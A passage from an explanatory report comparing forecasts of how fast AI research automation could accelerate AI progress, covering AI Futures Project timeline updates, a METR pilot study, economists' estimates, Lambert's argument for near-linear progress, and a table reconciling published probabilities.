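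Compute also affects when the take-off starts. The forecasters' previous model, from April 2025, gave January 2027 as the date when AI would code better and faster than a company's best engineers. The new model gave December 2031. Of the five-year difference, about one year came from including experimental compute, and another from expecting slower growth in chips and staff. Most of the rest came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding.

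Later updates moved the forecast start earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters reported that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in their 2025 scenario. They also began to simulate the leading model's training run, which made very fast take-offs less likely in their forecasts. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining barely changed their results, so its effect seems to depend on how a forecasting model represents it. One forecaster also gave a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would make any take-off last at least six months.

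These later forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they show what the constraints allow rather than what governments and companies will choose to do.

| Model | Chips | Spending | Limits | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Growing, with AI's help | Set in advance, up to a cap | Bottlenecks from machines and experiments | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
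| GATE | Growing, at rising cost | Chosen to maximise consumption | Maximum hardware and software efficiency | Economic growth 2–20 times the usual rate |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed | None on new chips | Software 6–16 years from its limits | Probably over 3 years of progress in one |
| AI Futures Project | Growing, without AI's help | Part of the compute forecast | Scarce experiments and a limit to intelligence | 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding |

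The AI Futures Project row gives Lifland's adjusted probability. None of the four models treats data as a separate constraint. Lifland accounts for it by hand and thinks this constraint would delay automated coding a little.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, reports estimates from 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

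Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much. They saw more room for acceleration in improvements made after a model's initial training. When they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their median forecasts moved to 20.5% and 18%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable in time.

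The groups were very small, and they answered before METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Even if the whole field moved at twice its 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, it would need four times that pace in 2028 to meet the deadline.

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The warning shows that senior people at the leading companies take a fast take-off seriously. It describes what could happen, so it can't be compared directly with a probability estimate.

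Ege Erdil has argued that compute would soon stop an explosion driven by software alone. In a debate in November 2026, he still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. A forecaster can therefore doubt that software alone can sustain an explosion and still consider a fast take-off within a few years a serious possibility.

Economists expect AI to raise growth much less than it does in the growth models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave an average probability of 14% to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots run factories. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5% a year, compared with an overall forecast of 2.5%. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth exceeds 20% well before full automation. The disagreement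 is about how capable AI would affect the economy, and faster AI research alone wouldn't settle it.

### Lambert's case for near-linear progress

Lambert, who trains language models, expects friction to weaken each round of AI self-improvement, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that automated research works best on a single measurable target, such as the loss of a small model, while good researchers have to improve many things at once without damaging others. Lambert says more than 90% of the work after a model's initial training goes into the last 1–3% of performance. AutoML, an earlier field that tried to automate model design, attracted great excitement between 2017 and 2022 but didn't change Lambert's job as a researcher.

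Another constraint is that it is hard to use many agents at once. A researcher may benefit greatly from 3 or 4 agents and somewhat from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a job can run in parallel and 10% can't, even unlimited workers can make it at most ten times faster.

Companies also have limited money and chips, and people decide which projects get them. Lambert doubts that managers will hand billions of dollars of compute to AI systems to use as they like.

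The argument about parallel work is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on current AI being weak. Trammell reached a similar conclusion from growth theory. The argument about management is weaker, because AI systems could learn to assign tasks to other AI systems. Competition might also push companies to give AI systems more compute if their experiments produced useful results.

The acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with Lambert's view, since he predicted at least a year of rapid progress while researchers made the easy improvements. Progress that kept speeding up for several generations after AI had automated most coding would count against his view. Whether progress is "linear" also depends on how it is measured. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady exponential rise in effective compute already looks like a straight line, so Lambert and someone who expects exponential progress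 might draw the same graph.

### Different constraints or different events?

Many of the published probabilities refer to different events.

| Forecast | Event | Chips | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 3 years of progress in one | Fixed | None | about 60% |
| Tadepalli | Software progress that keeps accelerating | Fixed | None | 49% of simulations |
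| Davidson | At least a 100,000-fold gain in one year | Fixed | None | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years of progress in one | Fixed | None | about 20% |
| Lifland | Automated coding to superintelligence in under a year | Growing | None | 30% |
| METR pilot, experts | Six years of progress in two | Growing | 2029 | 20% |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | Six years of progress in two | Growing | 2029 | 8% |
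| Erdil | An intelligence explosion | Growing | 2029 | about 20% |

On Davidson and Houlden's scale, a 100,000-fold gain equals five years of progress. Davidson's 10–40% estimate for that gain should therefore fall between their 60% for three years of progress and 20% for ten, and the three figures fit together well. Tadepalli's 49% concerns whether progress keeps accelerating, however slowly, so it could be right even if no single year brought dramatic change.

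A forecast with a deadline depends on when AI takes over research as well as on what happens afterward. Someone who expects full automation in 2035 could give a low probability for a 2029 deadline and still predict an extremely fast take-off. A shortage of chips or money before automation would lower the probabilities in forecasts with deadlines but would not slow the eventual take-off.

Other disagreements are about the constraints themselves. Davidson and Houlden's 60% can't be right if experiments limit research as tightly as machines limit manufacturing, however one defines an explosion. Lifland thinks better judgement could get much more out of a limited number of experiments, while Lambert expects the growing complexity of AI research to offset most of that gain.
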